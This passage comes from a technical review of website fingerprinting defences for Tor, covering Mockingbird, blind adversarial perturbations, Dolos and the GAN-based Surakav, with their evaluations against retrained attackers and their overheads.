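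To follow the plan, each side has to know when a burst has ended so that it can add the right number of dummies. Rahman and colleagues suggest sending the dummies once no real cells have arrived for a set time. Mathews and colleagues consider detecting the end of a burst a serious obstacle. The browser can tell when the website has answered all its requests, but the relay sees only encrypted cells and has to guess. If it waits a long time, small delays accumulate from burst to burst. With a short wait, it may end a burst too early, because data from the website still has several hops to travel. The traffic then splits into more bursts than planned, and every later instruction applies to the wrong burst. The live version of Walkie-Talkie had both problems.

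With Mockingbird, an outdated plan may also fail to fool the detector, because a change that works on the stored sequence may not work on the current page load. Rahman and colleagues did not test this. Their figures of 58% overhead and zero delay depend on the stored page and the real one being the same.

Computing time is a smaller problem. With a graphics processor, Mockingbird needed about half a second for most sites and up to three seconds for some turn-taking traces. To save time, Rahman and colleagues suggest preparing several plans in the background for pages the user often visits, and accepting one large, wasteful change on a first visit. They also expect that smaller detectors could run on ordinary devices.

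A website could avoid much of the difficulty by defending itself. The operator of an onion service knows what is on its pages, and could use Mockingbird to decide how much to pad existing files and which dummy files to add. The pattern would then be part of the page, so no relay would have to produce it. If the operator changed the pattern every hour or day, an attacker would have to keep collecting new recordings, and on a little-visited site those extra visits might attract attention. However, this would protect only the sites that adopt it.

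The remaining proposal, which Rahman and colleagues left for future work, was to alter the traffic in the same way for every page. Research on images had shown that a single fixed pattern, such as a printed patch, can make a classifier mislabel many different pictures. A comparable pattern for traffic would need no stored sequence and no knowledge of what the website was about to send.

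## Perturbations computed in advance, and the test of a retrained attacker, 2021 to 2023

Mockingbird plans its dummy cells from a stored copy of the page, but Rahman and colleagues had not tested whether a plan made from one load would protect the next load. Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested this with Mockingbird's public code in *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks*. They took ten pairs of traces from each of ten sites and applied the dummies computed for one trace in a pair to the other. The dummies protected the other trace only 18% of the time.

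Two teams found ways to compute perturbations in advance for unseen traces, and both reported that deep classifiers mislabelled more than 90% of defended traces. The first team's main results came from tests against a static attacker, and most of the protection disappeared when other researchers retrained the attacker.

### One generator for every trace

In *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*, Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020) adapted the fixed patterns used in image research to live traffic. They call their perturbations blind because the software applies them without knowing which cells will come next.

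Mockingbird and WF-GAN compute a separate change δ for every trace x. The simplest blind version looks for one δ that works on all of them:

maximise over δ: the sum over all training traces x of ℓ( f(x + δ), f(x) ).

Here f is a website classifier and f(x) is the label it gives the undefended trace. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the classifier's answer for the altered trace moves away from that label. Nasr and colleagues found that they could fool classifiers better by training a generator G, a small neural network that turns random numbers z into a pattern G(z). It also gives a different pattern for every z. Their full objective is

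maximise over G: the average over z of [ Σₓ ℓ( f(M(x, G(z))), f(x) ) + R(G(z)) ].

M and R keep the traffic valid. M, the remapping function, turns the generator's raw output into a trace that could occur on a real network.

1. G outputs one number for each of the 5,000 places in a trace.
2. M picks the n places whose numbers are furthest from zero, where n is the budget of dummies.
3. In each of those places M inserts an outgoing dummy if the number is positive and an incoming one if it is negative. Every later cell moves along by one place.

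Suppose n is 2 and the two largest numbers are +0.9 in place 3 and −0.7 in place 8. The twelve-cell trace from earlier, with bursts of 2, 3, 1, 4, 1, 1, grows to fourteen cells, with bursts of 3, 3, 1, 5, 1, 1. The same z would add the same two dummies in the same places to any other page's trace.

Picking the largest numbers gives no useful gradient, because a slight change in G's output usually leaves the chosen positions the same. Nasr and colleagues work around this by computing the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the altered trace and passing it directly to G, bypassing M.

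The generator can also delay real cells. M then limits the average delay and how much the delays vary. R comes from a discriminator that learns, as in a GAN, to tell generated delays from ordinary network jitter, so G also learns to produce delays that resemble this jitter.

### What the blind perturbations achieved against a static attacker

The final version, *Defeating DNN-Based Traffic Analysis Systems in Real-Time With Blind Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), comes with working software called BLANKET. It is a pluggable transport, an add-on that disguises the traffic between a Tor user and a bridge (an entry relay that Tor does not list publicly). At the start of a session, the user's software generates a set of patterns and shares them with the bridge, so each end can identify the cells to discard. G is trained before any browsing, which took five hours on one graphics card. BLANKET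 does not protect the user from the bridge's operator.

The table gives the share of traces that two classifiers mislabelled when the defence only added dummies. Without a defence, Deep Fingerprinting classified 92% of traces correctly and Var-CNN 93%.

| Dummy cells | Stated data overhead | Deep Fingerprinting errors | Var-CNN errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 49.6% | 80.3% |
| 500 | 11% | 91.8% | 96.8% |
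| 1,000 | 25% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 97.7% | 99.0% |

With 500 dummies, patterns trained against Deep Fingerprinting fooled a differently built network about 86% as often as they fooled Deep Fingerprinting. Delays that resembled jitter and varied by only about 20 milliseconds made Var-CNN mislabel 89% of traces.

The stated overheads are too low for most pages because they equal n / (5,000 − n), which is correct only for a page that fills all 5,000 places. For a page of 1,000 cells, 500 dummies are an overhead of 50%. Protection also varied widely between sites. Even when Nasr and colleagues trained a generator for just one site, 500 dummies made Deep Fingerprinting mislabel only 4% of that site's traces in the worst case.

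A larger problem is that these classifiers had trained only on undefended traffic. Nasr and colleagues compared their 91.8% with a 59.8% drop in accuracy for Mockingbird and concluded that theirs was the better defence. But Rahman and colleagues had measured Mockingbird against a retrained attacker, so the two figures measure different things.

### Dolos: patches that depend on a secret

Shan and colleagues modelled their defence, Dolos, on the printed patches that fool image classifiers. A traffic patch is a sequence of dummy cells. Dolos uses sample traces of a website to compute a separate patch for each user, then stores the patch until that user visits the site. It can therefore protect only sites it already has traces of, whereas a blind perturbation can protect any page.

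To protect visits to site W, Dolos picks a decoy site T and searches for the patch p that makes W's traces look most like T's to a neural network:

minimise over p: the average of D( Φ(Π(p, x, s)), Φ(x′) ), with p no longer than the budget allows.

Here x is a trace of W and x′ is a trace of T. Π inserts the patch into x according to a schedule s. The feature extractor Φ, part of a network trained to recognise websites, turns a trace into a list of numbers, and D is the straight-line distance between two such lists. Averaging over many traces and schedules is why the patch still works on page loads that nobody has recorded.

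Dolos assumes that an attacker may have its source code and can run it, but only with a different secret from the user's. The user's software makes the secret from a number that changes with time, the user's private key and, optionally, something specific to the site. The secret selects a decoy from a pool of 400,000 sites, limited to those whose features are far from the real site's, and sets the exact length of the patch. Two users visiting the same site will almost always get different decoys.

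Dolos also hides the patch within the trace by cutting it into pieces of ten dummies and, at the default data overhead of 30%, inserting one piece at a random position in every stretch of about 33 real cells. Because the same patch is reused over many visits, an attacker could look for sequences that keep recurring, so on each visit the software also reverses the direction of a random fifth of the dummies. Shan and colleagues tested this attack using 100 visits by one user to one site. It succeeded 92% of the time without the reversals and 5% of the time with them.

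Computing a patch took 19 seconds on a graphics card, or 43 seconds on an eight-core processor. Shan and colleagues tested Dolos on the Deep Fingerprinting recordings of 95 sites and on a larger set of 900 sites, always with attackers who had trained on Dolos's output under a different secret. At 30% overhead, the five attacks they tried mislabelled at least 94.4% of traces, even when the attacker's network or recordings differed from the defender's. On the 95-site recordings, they measured a worst-case error rate of 10% for WTF-PAD, 31% for FRONT and 69% for Mockingbird, all at higher overheads. Six weeks after Dolos computed a patch, attackers who had trained on fresh recordings still mislabelled more than 93% of traces.

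### Retraining the attacker

Nasr and colleagues had also tried retraining. They first trained a Deep Fingerprinting network, then generated blind perturbations of every kind, added the altered traces to the training data and continued training. Against 500 dummies, this network identified 24% of traces, up from 8% without the extra training but below its 92% on undefended traffic. They left better countermeasures to future work.

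The first Dolos paper, by Shan and colleagues, gives two conflicting figures for how much of the blind perturbations' protection remains after the attacker retrains. One, 76%, matches the 24% accuracy that Nasr and colleagues had published. The other, 16%, comes from tests that the paper mentions only briefly.

Gong and colleagues, who designed Surakav, tested the blind perturbations in an open-world simulation. The perturbations cut the true positive rate by over 94% against a static attacker but by only 4% against a retrained one.

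Mathews and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 when they re-evaluated nine defences. Between November 2021 and January 2022 they recorded 19,000 loads of monitored pages, with 20 visits to each of ten pages on each of 95 popular websites. They added 19,000 loads of other sites for the open world. They recorded everything at each of Tor Browser's three security levels, the strictest of which blocks most scripts. Their attackers were CUMUL, a simple neural network, Deep Fingerprinting and Tik-Tok. They left out Var-CNN because its results were less stable across datasets.

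Mathews and colleagues first repeated the original procedure for the blind perturbations, training the generator against a Var-CNN network that had seen only undefended traffic, and confirmed that the generator's output fooled that network. They then trained a new network on this output, as an attacker would. The new network identified 89.6% of traces at the default security level and 90.1% and 93.1% at the two stricter levels, compared with about 95% for undefended traffic. In the open world, the attack reached 99% precision and 99% recall.

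This is far from the 24% that Nasr and colleagues had measured, probably because the two studies differ in who trains last. The main tests by Nasr and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's network. If that also applied to the hardened network, the defender could train a new generator against it. Mathews and colleagues instead let the attacker train last. The user's software and the bridge both need the generator, so anyone can obtain it, and the attacker can train on its output.

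The defence also had high overheads. With the settings that Nasr and colleagues recommended, it added 20% more data across the whole dataset, but the average increase per page was 370%. The time overhead was 411%, mostly from delays to real cells, although users would not notice the portion that occurred after the page had loaded.

Other defences had similar problems. The table compares their designers' results with those of Mathews and colleagues at the default security level. The comparison is rough because the recordings differ.

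| Defence | Best attack accuracy, designers | Best attack accuracy, 2023 | What the 2023 attacker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind perturbations | 16% or less | 89.6% | Trained on the generator's output |
| DFD (lengthens bursts by random percentages) | Under 15% | 94.2% | Trained on the full range of percentages, and used timing |
| BiMorphing (pads bursts to resemble another site's) | 19% | About 80% | Used deep networks |
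| HyWF (splits traffic over two internet connections) | 36% | 56.8% | Ran the defence ten times on each training trace |

The DFD evaluation trained its attacker on traffic in which every burst grew by the same percentage, then tested it on traffic in which the percentage varied. An attacker who knows the defence would train on traffic with varying percentages.

Mathews and colleagues concluded that defence papers should meet a higher standard, with better experiments and attackers who adapt to the defence. In *DeTorrent*, Holland, Oh and colleagues (2023) started from the same premise and looked for a defence unpredictable enough to withstand a retrained attacker.

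### A contest in which the attacker moves last

The disagreement over these results comes down to who chooses first. Let D be the defence, a rule that turns a real trace x and some random numbers r into a defended trace, using only dummies and delays and staying within a budget. Let F be a classifier, and y the page that the user really visited. The defender wants the D that achieves

min over D of max over F of P[ F(D(x, r)) = y ],

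where P is the probability over all page loads and all values of r. Reading from the left, the defender picks D, the attacker sees it and picks the best F for it, and the result is the attacker's accuracy. The attacker knows the rule D but not the particular r behind each trace.

A test with a static attacker measures P[ F₀(D(x, r)) = y ], where F₀ is the classifier that did best on undefended traffic. F₀ is one of many classifiers available to the attacker, so the static score can't exceed the highest accuracy that any of them could reach on the defended traffic, and it can be far lower. Adversarial perturbations are good at minimising the static score, which is much easier than minimising that highest accuracy.

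In an invented example, page A has 100 cells, page B has 200, and the user visits them equally often. The attacker sees only the total number of cells and labels any visit with more than 150 as page B. Without a defence, the attacker is always right.

Suppose the defender now adds 60 dummies to every load of page A. Page A now has 160 cells, so an attacker using the old threshold of 150 labels it as page B. The attacker's accuracy falls to 50%, because only page B's loads still get the right label. An attacker who retrains sees loads of 160 and 200 cells, moves the threshold to 180 and labels every load correctly again.

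Suppose the defender instead adds a random number of dummies, from 0 to 200, to every load of either page. Page A now has between 100 and 300 cells and page B between 200 and 400. A load with fewer than 200 cells must be page A, and one with more than 300 must be page B. From 200 to 300 cells, the two pages are equally likely, so the attacker can only guess. Half of all loads fall in that range, so the best possible accuracy is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

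| Defence | Data overhead | Accuracy with old threshold | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 dummies for A | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 0 to 200 random dummies for both | 67% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 100 dummies for A | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The 60 dummies do better than the random ones on the static test, but they give no protection once the attacker retrains. The defence in the last row, which follows the same idea as Walkie-Talkie, gives both pages exactly 200 cells. It needs no randomness and has half the overhead of random padding, but the defender has to know both page sizes in advance.

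Random dummies give protection only to the extent that they make the pages' traffic overlap. If two pages differ by g cells and each load gets between 0 and w random dummies, with w at least g, an attacker's best possible accuracy is ½ + g/(2w). Reducing accuracy to 60% in the example would take up to 500 dummies per load, a data overhead of 167%.

The blind perturbations behaved much like the 60 dummies. Nasr and colleagues had generated 5,000 patterns, measured the distances between them and concluded that an attacker could not easily detect them. But their objective rewards G only for errors by a fixed f and for natural-looking delays, not for making different pages look alike, so a new network could still tell the pages apart.

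Real traces have thousands of features, and researchers cannot test every possible classifier on them, so they train a few networks and report the best result. Even the accuracy of a retrained attacker is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. A stronger attack could raise it, unless a proof caps the accuracy of every possible classifier.

### How much Dolos's secret protects

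In the formula, Dolos's secret is part of r. But the software keeps the same secret over many visits, while FRONT draws new random numbers for every page load.

If a user's secret adds 130 dummies to page A on every visit and 10 to page B, giving totals of 230 and 210, an eavesdropper who sees these sizes can tell that the user is loading two different pages, but not which is which. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can separate sites defended by Dolos in this way without being able to name them. But an eavesdropper who learns what the user was loading at one particular moment, perhaps from a public forum post, could recognise that page on every later visit until the secret changes. Dolos can limit the damage by changing secrets regularly, which requires computing new patches.

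The attacker in the main tests was also weaker than a real one could be, because it trained on traffic made with one wrong secret per site and so learned links between sites and decoys that did not hold for the victim. An attacker who doesn't know the secret should train on many. When Shan and colleagues tried this on the 900-site recordings, protection fell to 87% at its lowest, and none of the other countermeasures they tested lowered it as much. I consider 87% a fairer headline figure than 94%. The attacker then identified the site correctly for about one trace in eight, compared with one in 900 for random guessing. This is still far better protection than the blind perturbations gave against retraining.

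Other assumptions favour Dolos. The attackers saw only the direction of each cell. Dolos never delays real cells, so an attack like Tik-Tok could use their timing. Shan and colleagues left defending against such attacks for later work. They also tested Dolos only in a closed world, on recorded traces rather than live traffic.

The published version, *Patch-based Defenses against Web Fingerprinting Attacks* (2021), describes Dolos as "provably robust to any attack under specific, but realistic, assumptions". The theorem in the earlier version covers an attacker who has to tell just two sites apart, W and T, and limits the attacker's success rate to

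½ × (1 + C).

C is computed by pairing each trace of W with a trace of T so that as many pairs as possible are close in Φ's features. It is the share of pairs that are still too far apart for the dummies to bring together. If the dummies can close every gap, C is zero and the attacker can do no better than guess at random. Shan and colleagues estimated C for 500 pairs of sites and found that a reasonable data overhead brought it to about zero.

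The theorem assumes that the attacker uses the defender's fixed feature extractor Φ, but a real attacker can train a new network on the raw trace. Shan and colleagues tried to train a classifier that avoids Φ's features, and it recognised only 8% of undefended traces, which suggests that packet directions alone contain few other useful features. Timing might still provide some. The formula also lets the defender choose the best change to each trace after seeing the attacker's classifier, whereas Dolos has to fix its patches beforehand. The theorem therefore describes an ideal defender with a large enough budget and does not guarantee that Dolos's patches reach that limit. Mathews and colleagues did not include Dolos among their nine defences, so it did not undergo the independent test that revealed the weakness of the blind perturbations.

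## Surakav, part one: a network that invents page loads, 2022

Gong and colleagues presented Surakav in 2022. Each time the user opens a page, a GAN generates the traffic pattern of a page load for a randomly chosen site, and Surakav sends the real traffic in that pattern. It is not designed to mislead any particular classifier. Earlier researchers had used GANs to disguise traffic from censors.

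### Generated traffic against censors

To block Tor, a censor has to distinguish Tor connections from other network traffic, so several teams trained GANs to make forbidden traffic resemble the permitted kind. FlowGAN, which Li, Zhou and colleagues published in 2019, learned six features of normal traffic and adjusted a live connection so that its features were close to those. Another tool, meek, hides Tor traffic inside an encrypted web connection to a host the censor allows, but classifiers could still recognise it from the statistics of its packets. Sheffey and Aderholdt trained a GAN to change those statistics as little as possible while making the traffic harder to classify.

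The closest precursor to Surakav is *GAN Tunnel* (2020), by Kazerooni and Rojas-Cessa. Its generator imitates a decoy application's traffic, and the software carries the user's real data inside that traffic. In tests against two classifiers built from many decision trees, the tunnel concealed which application the traffic came from. Gong and colleagues point out that it needs a separate GAN for every decoy application, which would be unworkable for hundreds of decoy websites.

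Getting past a censor is a different problem from hiding which page a user is loading. A censor decides whether to allow a connection, so the traffic only has to look like something permitted, and every user can imitate the same thing. An eavesdropper who fingerprints websites already knows that the user is on Tor and wants to know which page is loading. Traffic that passes for ordinary browsing can still reveal the page, since website classifiers train on ordinary browsing. Tamaraw's constant stream hides the page well, even though it looks like no real page load and a censor could easily spot it. A fingerprinting defence therefore needs a reason other than disguise to make its traffic realistic.

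Some tools aim at both problems. *Traffic Shaping for Network Protocols* (Pereira, Vilalonga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a component that sits between an application and the network and shapes only the first seconds of a connection, which many classifiers rely on most. A GAN trained on short recordings of visits to 1,000 popular sites would supply a schedule of packet sizes and waiting times. The component would delay and split real data to match the schedule, then let the rest of the connection run normally. The paper reports no measurements and leaves open whether generated schedules would give censors a new pattern to recognise. Shaping only the first seconds would leave later traffic exposed to website fingerprinting, though users could lengthen the shaped period.

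### From fooling a classifier to following a pattern

Gong and colleagues took the defeat of WTF-PAD as a sign that dummy packets without delays could hardly stop a strong classifier. They also noted that Tamaraw resisted attacks but wasted much of its overhead, because web pages arrive in uneven bursts that fit a constant rate badly.

Surakav keeps Tamaraw's central idea, which is to send traffic on a schedule that does not depend on the page. It replaces the single constant schedule with a new one for every page load, shaped like a real page load, with more incoming traffic than outgoing and large bursts among small ones. This schedule is the reference trace. (The defence takes its name from a hummingbird that changes colour with small movements.)

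For each page load, the software picks a site at random from the 100 the generator was trained on and uses fresh random numbers to generate a reference trace. The user's computer and the cooperating relay then send bursts of about the sizes in the trace, though they can deviate somewhat to reduce overhead. Because the trace doesn't have to suit the page the user is visiting, neither end needs to know anything about that page, which removes the obstacle that Mockingbird and WF-GAN both faced.

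### What goes into the generator and what comes out

The training data came from the largest collection of Tor traces then available, with 900 sites and 2,500 loads of each. Gong and colleagues picked 100 sites at random and used 1,000 loads of each. They converted every trace into a list of burst sizes and scaled the sizes to between 0 and 1.

The generator takes 600 numbers as input. The first 100 are the site label, a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen site, and the other 500 are drawn at random from a normal distribution. The label lets the software request a load of a particular site, such as site 37, and the random numbers determine which of that site's possible loads comes out. Without the label, the generator would have to learn to produce many different kinds of page from the random numbers alone.

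The generator and discriminator are both networks in which every number in one layer feeds every number in the next, without the sliding templates used in Deep Fingerprinting.

| Network | Input | Hidden layers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 100 label + 500 random | 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 1,400 burst sizes + 1 length |
| Discriminator | 100 label + 1,400 burst sizes | 2,048, 1,024, 512 | 1 score |

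The generator's output has room for 1,400 bursts because most traces in the training data had fewer. A small page might have only 200, so the generator also outputs a length, and the software cuts the list there. Without this cut, a short page would end in a long run of near-zero bursts. The generator produces no times, so Surakav draws the waiting times between bursts separately.

The discriminator takes a trace and its site label and returns a single score, which is high if the trace looks like a real load of that site.

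The third network, the observer, is a Deep Fingerprinting classifier that reads burst sizes instead of individual cells. Gong and colleagues trained it on real traces beforehand and kept it fixed, because training a GAN is already hard with two networks changing at once. During GAN training, the observer predicts the site for each fake trace that has fooled the discriminator. Surakav rewards the generator when this prediction is right, whereas WF-GAN rewarded its generator when a similar classifier was wrong.

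### Scoring the fakes: the WGAN-div loss

In the original GAN design, the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. When it becomes very good at this, it gives every fake a probability near zero, even the slightly better ones, so the generator gets almost no information about how to improve.

A remedy from 2017 measures how far apart the real and fake samples are. If the two sets were heaps of sand, the Wasserstein distance would be the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. This distance keeps shrinking as the fakes improve, even when they are still easy to detect. It also equals the largest gap a scoring function can produce between the average scores of real and fake samples, provided the score changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between samples. Without that limit, the function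 could widen the gap indefinitely by multiplying all its scores. A neural network can estimate the limited gap.

That limit is hard to impose on a neural network. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Divergence for GANs*, describe two earlier attempts. One forced the network's weights into a fixed range, which pushed it towards oversimplified functions. The other penalised the network whenever its steepness at sampled points differed from 1, but a limited number of samples cannot guarantee the limit everywhere. Their own method, WGAN-div, drops the limit and charges the discriminator for steepness. Gong and colleagues adopted it for Surakav. The discriminator D minimises

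L_D = E[D(fake)] − E[D(real)] + k × E[ ‖∇D(x̂)‖ᵖ ],

where E is an average over many samples and ‖∇D(x̂)‖ is the steepness of the score at x̂, a point between a real trace and a fake one. The first two terms push fake scores down and real scores up. Surakav uses k = 2 and p = 6, the values that worked best for Wu and colleagues. With these values, a steepness of ½ costs about 0.03, a steepness of 1 costs 2 and a steepness of 2 costs 128. Gentle slopes are therefore almost free and steep ones ruinous, so the discriminator can widen the gap only by finding real differences between the two kinds of trace.

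The generator's basic loss is the gap itself:

L_G = E[D(real)] − E[D(fake)].

The generator can change only the second term, but with the first term included, L_G falls towards zero as the fakes improve, so the designers can tell when to stop training. Gong and colleagues call L_G the estimated Wasserstein distance, though it is only related to the true distance because WGAN-div relaxes the limit on steepness.

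Surakav then adds the observer's verdict:

L*_G = L_G + α × L_O, with α = 0.02.

L_O is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the observer assigns to the site requested from the generator. If p is 90%, L_O is about 0.11. If p is 1%, which is chance level among 100 sites, L_O is about 4.6. The small weight reduces these values to 0.002 and 0.09. Gong and colleagues chose it because L_G was so much smaller than L_O that L_O would otherwise have dominated the training.

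### The training loop

Each round of training runs as follows.

1. The program takes 64 real traces with their site labels and generates 64 fakes for the same labels from fresh random numbers.
2. In each fake, it sets every burst after the generated length to zero. This is tail masking, and it makes fakes end as cleanly as real traces do.
3. It averages each real trace with its fake partner to get the halfway point x̂, where it will measure steepness.
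4. It updates the discriminator to reduce L_D.
5. In every third round, it passes the fakes with a positive score to the observer, computes L_O from them and updates the generator to reduce L*_G.

The discriminator gets three updates for each generator update because L_G is a good guide only when the discriminator is close to optimal. Otherwise, the generator would be learning to fool an outdated discriminator. The selection in step 5 keeps the observer from rewarding a fake that resembles the right site but is obviously not a real trace.

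The final version went through the 100,000 traces 600 times, with about 940,000 discriminator updates and 310,000 generator updates. Training was sensitive to its settings. When Gong and colleagues halved the step size, the estimated distance was still above 0.1 after more than 1,000 passes, and with much larger steps the losses swung wildly.

### How convincing the fakes are

At the end of training, the estimated Wasserstein distance was 0.016. Gong and colleagues gave the fakes to a Deep Fingerprinting classifier trained on real traces, which assigned 90% of them to the intended site. The figure was only 13% for a generator trained without the observer, so most of its fakes could pass as page loads of some kind but lacked the features that distinguish one site from another. The same settings worked on the 95-site Deep Fingerprinting recordings, where training finished after 253 passes with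 a distance of 0.023 and the observer again identified the intended site 90% of the time.

These results are good evidence that the generator learned something specific about each site, but weaker evidence that the fakes are realistic. The 90% comes from the same type of network as the observer, which the generator was trained to satisfy. As the perturbation defences showed, a network can learn to produce traffic that one classifier labels confidently for reasons that have little to do with how the page loads. A classifier of a different design would have been a more independent test. The distance of 0.016 has a similar weakness, because it comes from the discriminator that the generator was trained against.

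The third check was visual. For four randomly chosen sites, Gong and colleagues averaged many real loads burst by burst, did the same with the fakes, and plotted both averages. They nearly coincided, with large bursts in the same places, which makes it unlikely that the generator was merely exploiting quirks of the observer. But this comparison doesn't measure how much the fakes vary, so a generator that produced the average load every time would also have passed. Variety matters because the defence relies on an unpredictable pattern for each load. The discriminator evaluates individual traces and should penalise such repetition, but Gong and colleagues did not report a separate measure of variety.

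### Training, storing and distributing the generator

Training the generator took six hours on one consumer graphics card, using a 78 MB dataset. The trained generator produced a reference trace in about five milliseconds on a 2019 laptop, while Mockingbird took roughly half a second or more to compute a plan on a graphics processor.

The layers in the table contain about 5.8 million adjustable numbers, which take up 23 MB at four bytes each. Gong and colleagues reduced this to 3.4 MB by converting the numbers to integers, which take up less than five bits each on average. They generated several traces from the same random numbers with both versions and found no difference.

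Surakav suggests that Tor's directory servers, which already send every user the list of relays, could train the generator and distribute it. Between October 2020 and October 2021, these servers sent an average of 245 MB per second. If 2.56 million users each downloaded a 3.4 MB generator every ten days, traffic would rise by about 10 MB per second, or 4%. Updating every 30 days would add 1.3%. Before compression, the generator was 23 MB, and updating it every ten days would have added about 28%.

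Users may not need updates that often, because Surakav's patterns only have to look like page loads in general, whereas Walkie-Talkie's database has to match the current version of each page. A generator a few months out of date should still provide usable patterns, perhaps at a slightly higher overhead if pages have grown.

Gong and colleagues also argue that a generator takes much less bandwidth to distribute than recorded traces. That is true of the full training set, which would have used almost as much bandwidth as everything the directory servers already send, but it is less clear for a sample. At the training set's 780 bytes per trace, 3.4 MB would hold about 4,400 recorded loads, enough for nearly three months at 50 pages a day. The stronger argument against recordings is that an attacker could download them too. Surakav lets real traffic depart somewhat from its pattern, so an attacker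 who identified the recording a user was following could subtract it and study what was left. A generator produces a new pattern each time, which the attacker can only estimate.

### Whether realism or randomness protects the user

If traffic followed its reference trace exactly, and the trace were chosen independently of the page, every page would produce the same distribution of traces. No classifier could then identify which of n equally likely pages had been loaded with accuracy better than 1/n. Under these conditions, patterns that looked nothing like web traffic, or even a single constant pattern, would protect just as well as realistic ones.

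Witwer's undergraduate thesis, *State Machine Frameworks for Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2023), came close to testing this. He retrained Surakav's generator from its public code, on 100 sites with 1,000 traces each, but the results were rather poor, with most of the generated traces consisting largely of small bursts. He then defended the 19,000 traces that Mathews and colleagues had recorded from 95 sites, once with a simulation of Surakav, which adjusts each burst within limits to suit the waiting data, and once by replaying the patterns exactly. In both cases, the attackers trained on defended traffic.

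| Version | Data overhead | Time overhead | CUMUL | Deep Fingerprinting | Tik-Tok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser adjustment | 96% | 31% | 15.9% | 20.3% | 23.4% |
| Tighter adjustment | 126% | 33% | 15.4% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Exact replay | 1,234% | 258% | 4.1% | 1.05% | 1.6% |

With exact replay, Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy was one in 95, the same as chance, even though the patterns were unrealistic. That score probably overstates the defence slightly. The network was given only the first 10,000 cells of traces that exact replay had made many times longer, and a score of precisely one in 95 suggests that it learned nothing. CUMUL still got 4%, perhaps because Witwer removed the dummies sent after each page had finished loading, so a trace's length still partly revealed the page's size. But the result supports the argument that independence provides the protection.

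The unrealistic patterns were lists of small bursts in which the two sides constantly took turns, so the user's side had to send something for every few cells it received. Replaying them exactly multiplied outgoing traffic by about 157 and incoming traffic by a little over three. Even with adjustment, Witwer's data overheads were well above the 55% and 81% that Gong and colleagues measured on the live network with a better generator. The two studies used different recordings and one of them was a simulation, so not all of the difference comes from the generator. Still, one would expect such a difference if the main benefit of realism is efficiency, since a pattern shaped like a page load tends to have room for real data when the data arrives.

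Another experiment seems at first to show that realistic decoys give better protection. Gong and colleagues trained a second generator on page loads with turn-taking and used it to supply Walkie-Talkie with decoys in place of a database of real pages. They compared this version with Random-WT, which adds a random number of dummies to each burst and inserts some fake bursts. The two defences added almost the same amount of data, 86% and 88%. Deep Fingerprinting identified 83% of monitored visits under Random-WT and 38% with generated decoys, while its false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.1%. Gong and colleagues simulated the generated decoys but took the Random-WT figures from working software, which may explain some of the 45-point gap but probably not all of it.

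Besides realism, the two versions differ in how they use randomness. Random-WT draws a separate random number for each burst, so high and low draws tend to cancel out in the total. If a page has 100 bursts and each gets between 0 and 10 dummies, the total is about 500 dummies, give or take about 32. An attacker who looks only at total size can then distinguish this page from one that is 200 cells larger more than 99% of the time. If the defence instead makes one random choice for the whole load, adding anywhere from 0 to 1,000 dummies, the average number of dummies is the same, but the attacker's accuracy based on size falls to 60%, by the formula given earlier for random padding.

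Each generated decoy imitates a particular load of a particular site, and the choice of load affects the sizes of hundreds of bursts together. A decoy for a large page pads the whole trace heavily, while one for a small page adds very little. The generator learns these connections between bursts from real traffic. Some simpler rule might also produce them, and neither experiment compared realistic patterns with unrealistic ones that were equally coherent and had the same overhead.

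The independence argument applies only to the parts of the traffic that the pattern controls. If a defence lets real data influence burst sizes or timing, some information about the page leaks, and the realism of the fakes does not determine how much. *WFCAT* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2024), an attack co-developed by Surakav's first author, used the gaps between packets to identify over 59% of traces defended by Surakav.

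Gong and colleagues suggest that a future version of Surakav might tell the generator which page the user is about to visit, so that it could pick a decoy that fits well and needs fewer dummies. They add that the link between page and decoy would have to stay weak. If Surakav always disguised a news site as the same shop, an attacker who ran the defence would soon learn to connect that shop's pattern with the news site. The current version avoids this problem by choosing its site at random, so some patterns fit badly.

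## Surakav, part two: shaping live traffic, and the 2022 results

Surakav adjusts the reference trace to fit the real data, within limits. Following the trace exactly would protect the user best, but the browser would have to wait whenever the trace called for less data than the page needed, and the connection would fill with dummy packets whenever it called for more. A component called the regulator applies the limits, and its settings determine both the defence's overhead and how much information it leaks.

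### Taking turns on a random clock

Surakav runs on the user's computer (the client) and on a proxy, a cooperating machine on the far side of the eavesdropper. Each page loads in rounds.

1. The client takes the next two bursts from the reference trace, one outgoing and one incoming.
2. It draws a random waiting time and pauses for that long, or for 100 milliseconds if the draw is longer. Gong and colleagues call this cap ρ.
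3. It sends an outgoing burst. The size depends on the first reference burst and on how many real cells are waiting. One packet in the burst contains instructions for the size of the reply.
4. The proxy replies at once with an incoming burst, sized in the same way.

Real cells that do not fit wait for the next round. If the reference trace ends while the page is still loading, the client generates another and continues until the page has loaded.

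To model the waiting times, Gong and colleagues measured more than 25 million gaps between the starts of consecutive outgoing bursts in the generator's training recordings. They fitted a smooth curve to the logarithms of these gaps, so sampled waiting times are always positive. The average sampled time is about 42 milliseconds, which allows about 24 outgoing bursts a second.

Only the client controls the timing, and it draws the gaps independently of the page. Gong and colleagues therefore expected timing to leak very little, though Liang, Gong and colleagues (2024) later conceded in *TrapFlow* that attackers had found timing information to exploit. The end of a load may also leak information. Gong and colleagues describe nothing like Tamaraw's rounding up of packet counts, so longer pages should still tend to produce longer defended traces.

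### How far a burst may stray from the pattern

Let f be the size of the reference burst and r the number of real cells waiting to go. A tolerance δ, between 0 and 1, sets two limits:

lower = (1 − δ) × f, upper = (1 + δ) × f, both rounded down.

The size of the burst that goes out is then

- the lower limit (and at least one cell) if r is below it, with dummies making up the difference,
- r itself if r lies between the limits,
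- the upper limit if r is above it, with the remaining cells held back.
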